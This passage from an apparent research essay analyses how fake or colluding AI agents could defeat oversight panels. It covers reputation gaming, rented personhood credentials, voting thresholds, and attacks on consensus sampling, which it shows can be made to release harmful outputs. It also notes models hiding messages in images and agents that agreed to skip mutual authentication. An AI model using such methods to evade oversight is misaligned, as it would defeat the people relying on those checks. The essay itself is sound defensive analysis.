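All these limits depend on how many links an operator can obtain. Tran and colleagues assume that links to fake identities are scarce because people form links through real relationships, which take effort. Software agents have no offline friendships, and an operator can have its agents request links from thousands of others with almost no effort. If 1% of 10,000 honest agents accept, the operator has 100 links, enough for about 100 votes in SumUp.

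Honest agents that run on the same model may also fall for the same trick, in which case a limit based on how many were fooled gives little protection.

AgentValve lets new sellers gain trust without relying on friendship. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of the TrustRoots, a set of agents that the system assumes to be honest. After that, it gains trust through positive feedback on paid work. Splitting one fee among many fakes brings no extra trust. The TrustRoots can also limit how much trust they grant in a given period, so whoever selects them and sets those limits controls how quickly strangers can enter.

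Paid work is a better basis for trust than a free endorsement, but a capable AI system may be able to do plenty of it. An operator that starts with $1 of trust can receive at most $1 in payments at once. If the buyers are satisfied, the limit doubles after each round, reaching $1,024 after ten. By then the operator has been paid $1,023 for $1,023 worth of satisfactory work. If the work costs less than that to do, the operator makes a profit while building up the trust it will later abuse.

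Seuken and Parkes emphasise the difference between trust that comes from strong social ties and trust that agents earn only by working for one another. Existing ties can make a system robust because an operator cannot easily create them. Agents that start as strangers lack this protection, so the system must limit how far trust passes from one agent to another.

### Good behaviour before a decisive vote

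A reputation system deters betrayal only if the agent has more to lose than to gain. Suppose an agent earns one unit in every round in which it behaves well. If it betrays the others, it gains G units once and nothing afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the agent values a unit in the next round compared with a unit now. Behaving well forever is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ),

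so betrayal pays if G is greater than 1/(1 − δ). In Loiseau's example, G is 2, and cooperation can last if δ is at least 0.5. If one decision is worth 1,000 units to the agent, δ must be at least 0.999. An operator who created an agent only to influence that decision does not value its future earnings at all, so no record of good behaviour, however long, gives it a reason to vote honestly.

The operator may not have to wait, because it can buy an established identity if the system allows transfers, as ERC-8004 does. A penalty after the vote also would not help much if the harm is irreversible. MiniRep, for example, updates an agent's record only after the group has chosen its answer.

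Systems that reward good behaviour make this attack stronger because an agent gains more influence the longer it waits. SumUp avoids part of the problem by using only negative feedback, so an attacker cannot gain voting power by voting correctly on items that do not matter to it. The attacker can still persuade honest users to link to it while it waits.

AgentValve rewards good behaviour, but it keeps the possible loss in proportion to the trust involved, because a payment of $1,000 needs $1,000 of capacity. A vote uses one unit of capacity whether the panel is approving a spelling correction or the release of a dangerous system, so the possible loss is not in proportion to the trust. A designer could require more trust for more serious decisions, but somebody would have to judge their seriousness correctly beforehand.

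A panel can give every reviewer an equal vote, however long their record. Suppose four attackers have each earned a weight of three through long records, while nine newer, honest reviewers each have a weight of one. The attackers win twelve to nine even if every honest reviewer votes correctly. With equal weights they would lose nine to four, although they could still win if three honest reviewers made a mistake.

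## Tying agents to verified people or operators

Giving every reviewer an equal vote protects a panel only if nobody controls several reviewers. Because software is easy to copy, a scheme could allow one vote per human instead of one per agent, and require every agent to show whose vote it is using. This depends on proof of personhood, a method of giving each human at most one credential, ideally without revealing who they are.

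### How to give each person only one credential

Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. They propose an event called a pseudonym party:

1. Before the event, each attendee creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private.
2. The doors close at a fixed time. After that, people may leave but not enter.
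3. Attendees pass along a line of organisers. Each organiser records the attendee's public key and marks the attendee with an ink stamp.
4. Attendees then move to a second room and cannot go back.
5. The organisers sign and publish the list of keys, along with data that lets anyone check the observers' video of the event.

Attendees may cover their faces, because the organisers only need to count them. The design assumes that at least one organiser and one of the servers that sign the list are honest. Someone could still collect several credentials by attending several parties, so Borge and colleagues suggest holding the parties at the same time in distant regions. The credentials also expire, so people have to keep attending.

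*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods that don't need such events. One relies on government documents. For example, an issuer can give one credential to each holder of a tax number, and record that the number has been used without recording which credential the holder received. Another uses biometrics. The issuer measures a feature such as an iris or fingerprint and compares it with those of earlier applicants. Nearly everyone can enrol this way, but the issuer has to trust the scanner.

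The remaining method uses a social graph, in which existing members vouch for newcomers. It is good at showing that a person exists but poor at showing that they have only one credential, because someone with two separate social circles may get one from each.

### A different pseudonym for each service

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and nobody can trace how the person uses it, even if the issuer and the services share their records. A service must therefore be able to refuse a second vote from someone it cannot identify. This can work as follows:

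1. The person keeps a private key, s, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list of valid keys.
2. The person gives the service a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that they hold a private key for some entry on the list without revealing which entry.
3. The person also sends a number called a nullifier. A simple version is N = H(s, service name), where H is a hash function. The proof must cover this calculation too, or people could invent new values of N.
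4. The service stores N and rejects anyone who tries to register with the same value again.

A person always produces the same N at the same service, but their N values at different services look unrelated. Borge and colleagues get the same result with a linkable ring signature, which shows that someone on the list signed a message and produces a tag that stays the same whenever that person signs for that service.

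An oversight panel that uses one service name for all its decisions can ban a reviewer who cheats. If it uses a new name for each decision, everyone still gets one vote per decision, but nobody can link a reviewer's votes across decisions, so the panel can't enforce bans or keep records of past behaviour. Two panels meant to check each other also need a common name, because otherwise one person could sit on both undetected.

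The limit on credentials per person applies separately to each issuer, and Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that no single institution controls access. A panel that accepts credentials from three issuers may therefore give one person three votes. Three such people could tie a vote against nine honest reviewers who each use one credential.

### Agents that carry proof of a person

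The largest current system is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises to create a credential called World ID. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that World had nearly 40 million app users but just over 17 million verified people, or about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World was struggling to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

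Businesses have since shown more interest. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reported in October that the video service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting the technology. On Zoom, a blue badge marks a participant as human and as the person they claim to be, which is more than a personhood credential is supposed to reveal.

World's AgentKit software, which ForkLog dates to March 17, 2026, also links agents to people by letting a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique human is behind it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that by October, World's new tools for banks also included agent verification.

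The cryptocurrency news site Unchained describes a demonstration in which agents bought hats for their users from a batch of 500, with a limit of one hat per verified human, so creating extra agents did not make anyone eligible for extra hats. Personhood credentials solve this kind of problem well because rationing hats does not depend on whether two agents think alike.

### Why a limit per person does not make agents distinct

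Tying each agent to a verified person does not ensure that an oversight panel's votes are independent. If three people run nine agents between them, a limit of one vote per person correctly reduces nine votes to three. But if nine people each delegate to one agent, and all nine agents run on the same model, every credential is valid and the panel counts nine votes, even though one flaw in the model could make all of them wrong.

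Fewer than nine people may control the nine votes. AgentKit works with a handful of popular agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so many verified people may rely on the same company's software. Anyone able to alter that software secretly could direct all their votes. A delegation also shows only that a person authorised the agent at some point, not that they have read the code the agent is reviewing or know how it voted.

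*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists Sybil-resistant agent identity as an open problem. Proof of personhood ties uniqueness to a human body or a person's relationships, and agents have neither. Xia and colleagues suggest that a workable definition of a unique agent might rest on model fingerprints, operator attestations or deposits, but they do not develop one. They also want a registration system that does not depend on a single registrar.

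The gap affects limits on AI agents' voting power as well as vote counts. An online organisation that wanted to stop agents from holding more than, say, a fifth of its voting power would first have to know which voters are agents.

### What else a scheme could count

A scheme could count something other than people:

| Unit | How to verify it | How one operator could still get several votes |
|---|---|---|
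| Person | Personhood credential and signed delegation | Rent or borrow other people's credentials |
| Legal operator | Company registration and signed delegation | Set up or buy more companies |
| Developer | Developer's signature on the software | Run agents from several developers |
| Model lineage | Developer's records or a model fingerprint | Use unrelated models or disguise a shared one |
| Machine | Hardware attestation | Buy or rent more machines |

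In a signed delegation, a person or company signs a statement that gives the agent's key, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. If the agent starts subagents, each can carry a further signed statement. The panel can then follow the chain back and count them all as one participant, but only for delegations that operators disclose.

One advantage of counting legal operators rather than anonymous people is that someone harmed by an agent knows whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone does not provide this information. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) names the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, among the organisations building ways to verify agents. However, a company can have many subsidiaries, so the panel should count ultimate owners, which requires accurate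 ownership records.

Developer signatures are easier to check, but they establish who wrote the software, when what matters is who runs it. Limiting each developer to one vote would stop a single company's product from filling a panel, but it would also make thousands of unrelated customers share one vote.

Model lineage is the unit most relevant to shared mistakes. A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers or internal numbers that helps identify its origin. It could reveal a connection that developers have not disclosed, such as the one suggested by the nearly identical wrong answers from Google's and Writer's models. But further training may change the pattern, and an operator could use one model to answer the test questions and another to vote. A fingerprint also cannot distinguish two honest customers of one model from one operator with two accounts.

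Hardware attestation could prevent that switch. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and can sign a statement about which program is running inside it. Everyone then has to trust the manufacturer, and Xia and colleagues note that researchers have broken the protection of Intel's SGX, one such technology. Attestation can show that nine machines are running approved software, but not whether one operator owns them all.

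A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but producing one is still slow for large models. Among the systems Xia and colleagues survey, one takes up to 15 minutes to prove a full run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and another takes 150 seconds for each word fragment from an 8-billion-parameter model.

A panel could apply several limits at once and require nine agents with different owners, developers and models. This would reduce shared mistakes but would be a weaker defence against a determined operator, who can easily get access to nine models and would mainly need eight more owners. Whichever limits the panel applies, ordinary software should enforce them rather than the agents. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which language-model agents that were supposed to authenticate each other sometimes agreed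 not to.

### Agent identity standards

Agent identity standards are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues list them among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, announced a group on the subject in its *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026). Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that Xia and colleagues classify as aimed directly at AI or agents are final.

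Identifying agents was also a recurring theme at IETF 127, a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session called AUDIT. The OAuth group maintains a standard that lets an application act for a user without their password, and WIMSE works on identities for running software. The AUDIT session dealt with tracing delegation and interactions among agents.

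A joint session of OAuth and WIMSE discussed the difference between the identity of a program and the identity of one running copy. Nine copies of a reviewer share one program identity, but each also has its own identity as a copy. A system administrator needs to tell the copies apart to shut down a faulty one, but a panel that counts them separately gets nine votes from one program.

Flanagan, who also co-wrote the personhood credentials paper, points out that identity and permission are separate questions. Identifying the software that made a request does not establish that it may carry the request out, and a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Neither check shows whether two authorised agents answer to the same operator, which a panel also needs to establish.

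### What renting a vote costs

An operator can pass identity checks by using credentials borrowed from real people. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass a check with their own credential and then hand the account to a bot. Bot operators already do something similar with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, by paying people a fraction of a cent to solve each one. Renting credentials makes a Sybil attack resemble collusion, because the votes belong to real, separate people but one operator casts them.

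If each credential rents for r and the operator uses f of them, the attack costs about rf. It pays if

(increase in the chance of success) × (value of the decision) > rf.

Suppose the nine honest voters from the running example must decide on a $1 million payment that they ought to refuse. Without an attack, they approve it about 10% of the time. The operator adds agents with rented credentials that always vote to approve:

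| Credentials rented | Chance of approval | The attack pays if each costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | $86,000 |
| 4 | 54% | $110,000 |
| 6 | 80% | $118,000 |
| 8 | 96% | $108,000 |
| 10 | 100% | $90,000 |

To make all these attacks unprofitable, a credential would have to rent for more than about $118,000. The actual price depends on what the owner risks. If an owner who gets caught loses access worth $1,000, and the scheme catches one in ten, the expected loss is $100. An owner who cares only about money would rent out a credential for slightly more than that, so six would cost the operator a little over $600.

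Choosing reviewers at random from a large pool helps much more than a modest penalty. Suppose 10,000 people hold credentials and the scheme picks nine of them for each decision. An operator who rents a third of the credentials (3,333) before the draw gets the payment approved 58% of the time. The attack is profitable only if each rental costs less than about $145.

This protection disappears if the operator can find the chosen reviewers after the draw, because renting five of the nine guarantees approval. Anonymous pseudonyms make reviewers harder to find, but those who want the money can come forward. The scheme should leave little time between the draw and the vote. It should also require owners to prove regularly that they still hold their credentials, so that an operator can't pay for a credential once and use it for many decisions.

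### Privacy, exclusion, coercion and the issuer's power

Information that ties an agent to a person can reveal private details about that person. Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. If services could link that agent to the user's other agents, they could learn far more about the user than they do from web browsing. Separate pseudonyms stop the credential from linking the agents, but other information the agents exchange can still link them. A panel can reduce this exposure by checking for common owners only among its own members, but it would then miss evidence from elsewhere that two members are connected.

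Biometrics also raise privacy objections. Fortune (2025) reported bans on World's technology in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. The company behind it replied that it stores no personal or biometric data and that verification information stays on the user's phone. This addresses the concern about a central database, but users must still trust the scanner, and Adler and colleagues note that it is hard to verify that such hardware has no back door.

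Requiring a credential also excludes people who can't get one. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They recommend offering several kinds of credential and keeping basic services open to people without one. This suits a website, but a panel that admits people without credentials is open to fakes again, and one that accepts several issuers gives extra votes to people with credentials from more than one.

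An employer, relative or government may also force people to hand over their credentials, and so pay almost no rent for them. Expiry dates limit how long a stolen or coerced credential is useful. Organisers of in-person events can also require each attendee to spend a moment in private, away from anyone who might be pressuring them. Neither measure helps much against a government that denies credentials to its critics, a risk Adler and colleagues also identify.

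The issuer itself could be the attacker and create credentials for people who do not exist. The cryptography that protects users' privacy also stops a panel from noticing that its reviewers are fictitious. This risk comes with the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. A pseudonym party is easier to check, because anyone can compare the number of published keys with the number of people in the video.

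A panel could also require each voter to hold credentials from two independent issuers and to use each credential only once. A corrupt issuer could then not create votes on its own, but anyone without both credentials would be unable to vote.

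## Decision rules that fall back on a safe default when voters may be fake

Some fake voters will pass any identity check, so a scheme also needs a voting rule that limits the damage they can do. Voting theorists have shown that when voters can freely create extra identities, a rule that treats two options alike can respond to little more than whether the vote is unanimous.

### What a fair rule can do when identities are free

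Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considered rules that ignore who cast each vote and may leave part of the decision to chance. The rules also had to meet three conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Participation: no voter does better by staying away.
- False-name-proofness: no voter does better by casting extra votes, whether or not these match the first one. This is the voting theorist's version of sybilproofness.

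With two options, the most responsive rule that meets these conditions is to choose an option if every vote supports it and otherwise toss a fair coin. The only other rules that meet them sometimes use the coin toss even when the vote is unanimous.

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* why extra votes are useless under the unanimity rule, which picks an option if all votes are for it and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Take a voter who prefers A. If everyone else votes for A, a single vote for A is enough to win. If the others are divided, the coin decides no matter how this voter votes. If everyone else votes for B, one vote for A forces a coin toss, and more votes for A change nothing. But the rule decides badly, since each option wins half the time even if 100 voters want A and only one wants B.

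The rule does worse with more options because it first draws two of them at random. If there are ten options and every voter ranks the same one first, that option wins at most 20% of the time.

Removing chance does not help. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, proved that no neutral rule without chance can satisfy both participation and a weaker form of false-name-proofness that covers only exact copies of a voter's own vote. An extra copy can't help the voter, by false-name-proofness. It also can't hurt, because the copy is itself a voter with the same preferences, and participation means that voting never makes a voter worse off. The result therefore can't depend on how many voters cast the same vote. With two options, the rule must give the same answer whenever each has at least one vote. If that answer is A, neutrality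 requires that swapping the names of the options change it to B. But both options still have votes after the swap, so the answer is still A, which is a contradiction.

Settling disagreements by coin toss would be a terrible way to oversee AI, because a harmful payment that nine reviewers refuse would still go ahead half the time if an operator's only agent approved it. A panel can avoid this by giving up neutrality between approval and refusal and making refusal the default. Requiring unanimous approval removes the need for a coin toss and is still false-name-proof, which guarantees only that extra identities give an operator no more power than the first, and the first can already block everything.

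### Charging for extra votes

Fakes are less useful if each one costs something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that the first vote is free and that every extra vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Suppose A has x_A votes and B has x_B, with A at least level and B holding at least one vote. The most responsive neutral rule then chooses A with probability

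min{1, 1/2 + c(x_A − x_B)}.

An option that receives all the votes is still certain to win. After a side's first vote, each further vote raises its chance of winning by at most c, the cost of an extra vote, so adding one never brings a net gain. If c is 0.15, a side that leads by five votes to two wins 95% of the time, and a side that leads by four votes always wins.

Near ties are rare in a large electorate, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the rule almost always picks the honest majority's choice as the number of voters grows. The rule is much less useful for small panels with high stakes. If an extra identity costs $100 and the decision is worth $1 million to the operator, c is 0.0001. When nine reviewers refuse and one approves, refusal then wins with a probability of just 50.08%. An extra identity would have to cost $62,500 for that eight-vote lead to guarantee refusal.

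The rule also fails if voters share the cost of fakes. With c at 0.15 and a two-two tie, each of A's two supporters can buy one extra vote. That raises A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 to gain 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the most responsive rule that withstands such deals, and it gives a side leading five to two only a 66% chance. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, this collusion-proof rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time, even as the number of voters grows without limit.

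### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, drop neutrality and treat one option as the status quo. They also pursue a different goal. Their rule does not try to make fakes useless, only to stop them from overriding the honest voters, and it needs an estimate of σ, the share of voters that are fake. A proposal passes only if its share of the votes is greater than

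1/2 + σ/2.

With h honest voters and f fakes, a proposal needs more than h/2 + f votes to pass. Even if every fake supports it, more than half of the honest voters must support it too, so fakes can't force a change that the honest majority doesn't want. If every fake opposes it, the honest voters together can still pass it when h > 2f. This means σ, the fake share of all voters, must be below one-third, which is the same limit as for Byzantine agreement without signatures. If σ is one-third or more, the fakes can block every change but still can't force one.

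Suppose the nine voters from the running example, each right 70% of the time, must decide whether to approve payments. The table covers the case where the fakes approve payments that should be refused and refuse payments that should be approved, and the panel knows how many fakes there are.

| Fakes | Approvals needed | Bad payment passes | Good payment passes | Bad payment passes, simple majority | Good payment passes, simple majority |
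|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 7 of 11 | 10% | 46% | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 9 of 13 | 10% | 4% | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 10 of 14 | 10% | 0% | 54% | 20% |

The higher threshold keeps the risk of a bad payment at 10%. That risk comes entirely from the honest voters' own mistakes and would be higher if they all ran on similar models. But the higher threshold also makes good payments harder to approve, because with four fakes, a good payment passes only if all nine honest voters approve it.

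No rule can avoid the one-third limit, as a panel of three with one fake member shows. Suppose two members approve a proposal and one refuses. If the fake refused, both honest members want the change, and a rule that blocks it would let the fake veto any change. If the fake approved, the honest members are split, so the status quo should stand. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can approve the proposal in the first case and keep the status quo in the second.

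#### When honest voters are missing

Absent voters lower the limit further. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, give an example with three honest voters who all favour the status quo and two fakes who want a change. If two of the honest voters don't vote, the fakes win two to one. The paper proposes adding virtual votes for the status quo. Two virtual votes would make the result three to two against the change, but the one active honest voter could then never pass a change that the fakes opposed.

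Let μ be the share of all voters who are honest but don't vote. Meir and colleagues proved that virtual votes can protect the status quo and still let honest voters change it only if

3σ + 2μ < 1,

and that no other rule does better. If a fifth of the voters are fake, the non-voters must make up less than another fifth. If the honest voters who do vote are a random sample of all honest voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 in a large electorate, so the non-voters can make up almost two-fifths.

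On an AI panel, an agent that crashes or replies too late is a non-voter. Random crashes are easier to handle than an attacker that can delay specific honest agents, because the attacker can choose to delay the ones that would have voted against it.

#### Estimating the share of fakes

These rules depend on an estimate of σ, the share of voters who are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If the estimate is too low, the rules give less protection. For example, a panel that expects two fakes among eleven voters sets its threshold at 59%. If there are four fakes instead, a payment needs approval from eight of thirteen voters, and a bad payment passes 27% of the time instead of 10%.

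If registration is open, an operator can wait until the sample has been taken and then add more identities. Inspection also finds only the fakes that an inspector can recognise, and the 94 false reviewer profiles at OpenReview had all passed an email check. The formula covers colluders if σ includes their share, because the proof does not depend on why voters are hostile. However, inspecting identities does not reveal colluders.

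### Consensus sampling

A vote on whether an output is harmful helps only if honest reviewers can recognise the harm. Sometimes they can't, because a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing how probable an output is under several models, so that nobody has to judge the output itself. A language model assigns a probability to any text, which a program can calculate by multiplying the probabilities of successive fragments. If something hidden makes one model produce a particular output, that output will be far more probable under that model than under the others.

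The method takes k models and a number s, which is how many of them the designer assumes are safe. It doesn't need to know which ones. It then works in rounds:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output, y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
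4. If y is rejected, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain and return nothing.

The probability of drawing y in step 1 is the average of all k values, which cancels the denominator in step 3. Each round therefore returns y with a probability equal to the average of its s lowest values. Suppose k is three and s is two. A corrupt model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a picture with a hidden message, while the other two models assign it one in a million. A round then returns this picture with a probability of one in a million.

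Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 100, the limit is one in 10,000. The guarantee holds for any definition of harm, even an unwritten one. It applies to a single request, so the risk can accumulate over many.

#### The price of caution

If each round returns an output with probability Z, the method abstains after all R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. More rounds therefore mean fewer abstentions but a weaker limit on risk. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that output. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output.

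If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the probability that the method abstains after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' own risk. Real language models may overlap far less, because a long answer can be worded in many ways. The method suits yes-or-no decisions better, since models that agree on the answer overlap completely.

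Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s set to two never did. It abstained in 37% of cases with one round and in none with four, although the formula predicts about 6% with four. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test, because the two honest sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

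The guarantee also requires that the probabilities in step 2 match each model's actual behavior. A scheme can ensure this if it runs every model itself, but not if it lets remote agents report their own probabilities. An agent that understates how likely it was to produce an output makes the method more likely to accept that output than it should be. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.

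### Fixed and proportional thresholds

The example below extends Kalai and colleagues' algorithm to panels that strangers can join, a case they do not examine. Three honest models always give the same good answer to a request. An operator adds fakes that always give the same harmful answer. The designer can fix s at three, the number of honest models, or set it to a majority of k, so that it grows with the panel. The table shows the chance that a single round returns each answer.

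| Fakes | Good answer, s fixed at 3 | Harmful answer, s fixed at 3 | s as a majority of k | Good answer, s as a majority | Harmful answer, s as a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2/5 |

With s fixed at three, the three lowest values for the harmful answer are always the honest models' zeros, so no number of fakes can get it released. But three fakes can also assign zero to every good answer, which makes the method always abstain.

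When s is set to a majority of k, fakes raise s by joining. With four fakes among seven models, s is four. The four lowest values for the harmful answer are three zeros and a one, which average one-quarter. Good answers have no chance of being returned, so any answer the method returns is harmful. Over ten rounds, it returns the harmful answer 94% of the time.

A fixed s therefore needs a different kind of assumption from the Byzantine bounds. To prevent harmful releases, the designer must know that at least s of the models are safe, but needs no limit on the number of fakes. That limit matters only for ensuring that the scheme returns answers. Admitting unknown models also brings no benefit, because an additional model can never raise the average of the s lowest values, and so can never make any output more likely.

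Ordinary votes involve the same choice. Suppose a panel of nine honest members passes an action once it has five approvals. Five fakes can then pass anything. If five refusals block an action instead, five fakes can block anything but can't force anything through. Under a simple majority, fakes can pass or block actions, but it takes ten of them to pass one that all nine honest members refuse and nine to block one that they all approve.

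A rule that counts only refusals treats silence as consent, so an attacker could get a harmful action through by delaying the honest members' refusals. To prevent this, the panel should wait for a reply from every member on a fixed list before it acts. Consensus sampling avoids this problem because it needs a probability from every model.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents frequent abstention as a defect and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling to remove it. The rounds are the same, but the method records the outputs it rejects. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models gave it, leaving out the s lowest, and returns the output with the largest total.

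This last step relies on the values that fakes can most easily inflate. Suppose three honest models divide their probability equally between two good answers, and two fakes always give the same harmful answer. With s at three, each round returns a good answer a third of the time and never returns the harmful one. All three rounds fail 30% of the time, and the original method would then abstain. The new version instead scores each answer by the sum of its two highest probabilities, which is 2 for the harmful answer and 1 for each good answer, so it returns the harmful answer if any round sampled it. That happens in about 28% of all requests, although fewer than half of the models are fake. With ten rounds, the figure falls below 2%, because at least one round usually succeeds.

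The paper tested both methods on simulated groups of models. It measured how often an answer came from a safe model and how often the method abstained. In the remaining cases, the answer must have come from an unsafe model, though it was not necessarily harmful.

| Unsafe models in the group | Original: safe model | Original: abstained | Original: unsafe model | New version: safe model | New version: unsafe model |
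|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20% | 72% | 8% | 83% | 17% |
| Half | 16% | 73% | 12% | 81% | 19% |
| Colluding | 1% | 83% | 16% | 68% | 32% |

The new version gives many more answers from safe models, which the paper describes as a large gain in safety, but it also roughly doubles the share of requests that end with an answer from an unsafe model. That tradeoff is good for a chatbot whose users can ignore a bad reply, but poor for a panel that approves irreversible actions, where the earlier version's abstentions would have prevented some unsafe approvals.

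The experiments set s to a majority of the group, and the method's guarantee requires unsafe models to be a minority. An operator who can add models freely can break that condition. A further addition to the method excludes the model that gave the highest probability to an output later found to be unsafe. It identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy, but it assumes that models can't forge identities. If they can, an operator could bring an excluded model back under a new name.

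### When halting is itself a harm

The voting rules treat keeping the status quo as safe by definition, and consensus sampling does the same with abstention. But some decisions have no harmless default. If a panel is deciding whether to install an urgent security patch, an operator who wants to exploit the flaw gains as much from a stalled vote as from a wrong one.

In the earlier table of payments, with four fake voters, the higher threshold lowers the chance of passing a bad payment by 44 percentage points compared with a simple majority, but it also lowers the chance of passing a good one by 42. If one payment in a hundred is bad, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if passing a bad payment does more than about 95 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That ratio is plausible for the theft of a large sum but not for routine invoices.

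Passing blocked decisions to a human makes halting less harmful until the blocked decisions pile up. If a panel handles 1,000 decisions a day, fakes block all of them and each takes a person ten minutes, the backlog grows by 167 hours of work a day. Tired reviewers may then approve decisions without reading them, letting through the wrong decisions that the threshold was meant to prevent. A sudden rise in blocked decisions should therefore prompt a check on who is refusing. It does not prove an attack, since groups of language-model agents often stall even when none of them is malicious.

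Designers can sometimes choose what happens when a panel fails to agree. If an experimental agent may run only while the panel renews its permission every hour, it shuts off whenever the panel fails to agree. Fake voters could then stop the agent but could not keep it running against the will of the honest majority, as long as the threshold allows for their number. The same rule would be dangerous for software that controls a power grid, because enough fake voters could cause a blackout by refusing to renew. In such cases neither outcome is a safe default, and the panel has to keep the number of fake voters too low to block a decision, which it can do only by controlling who joins.
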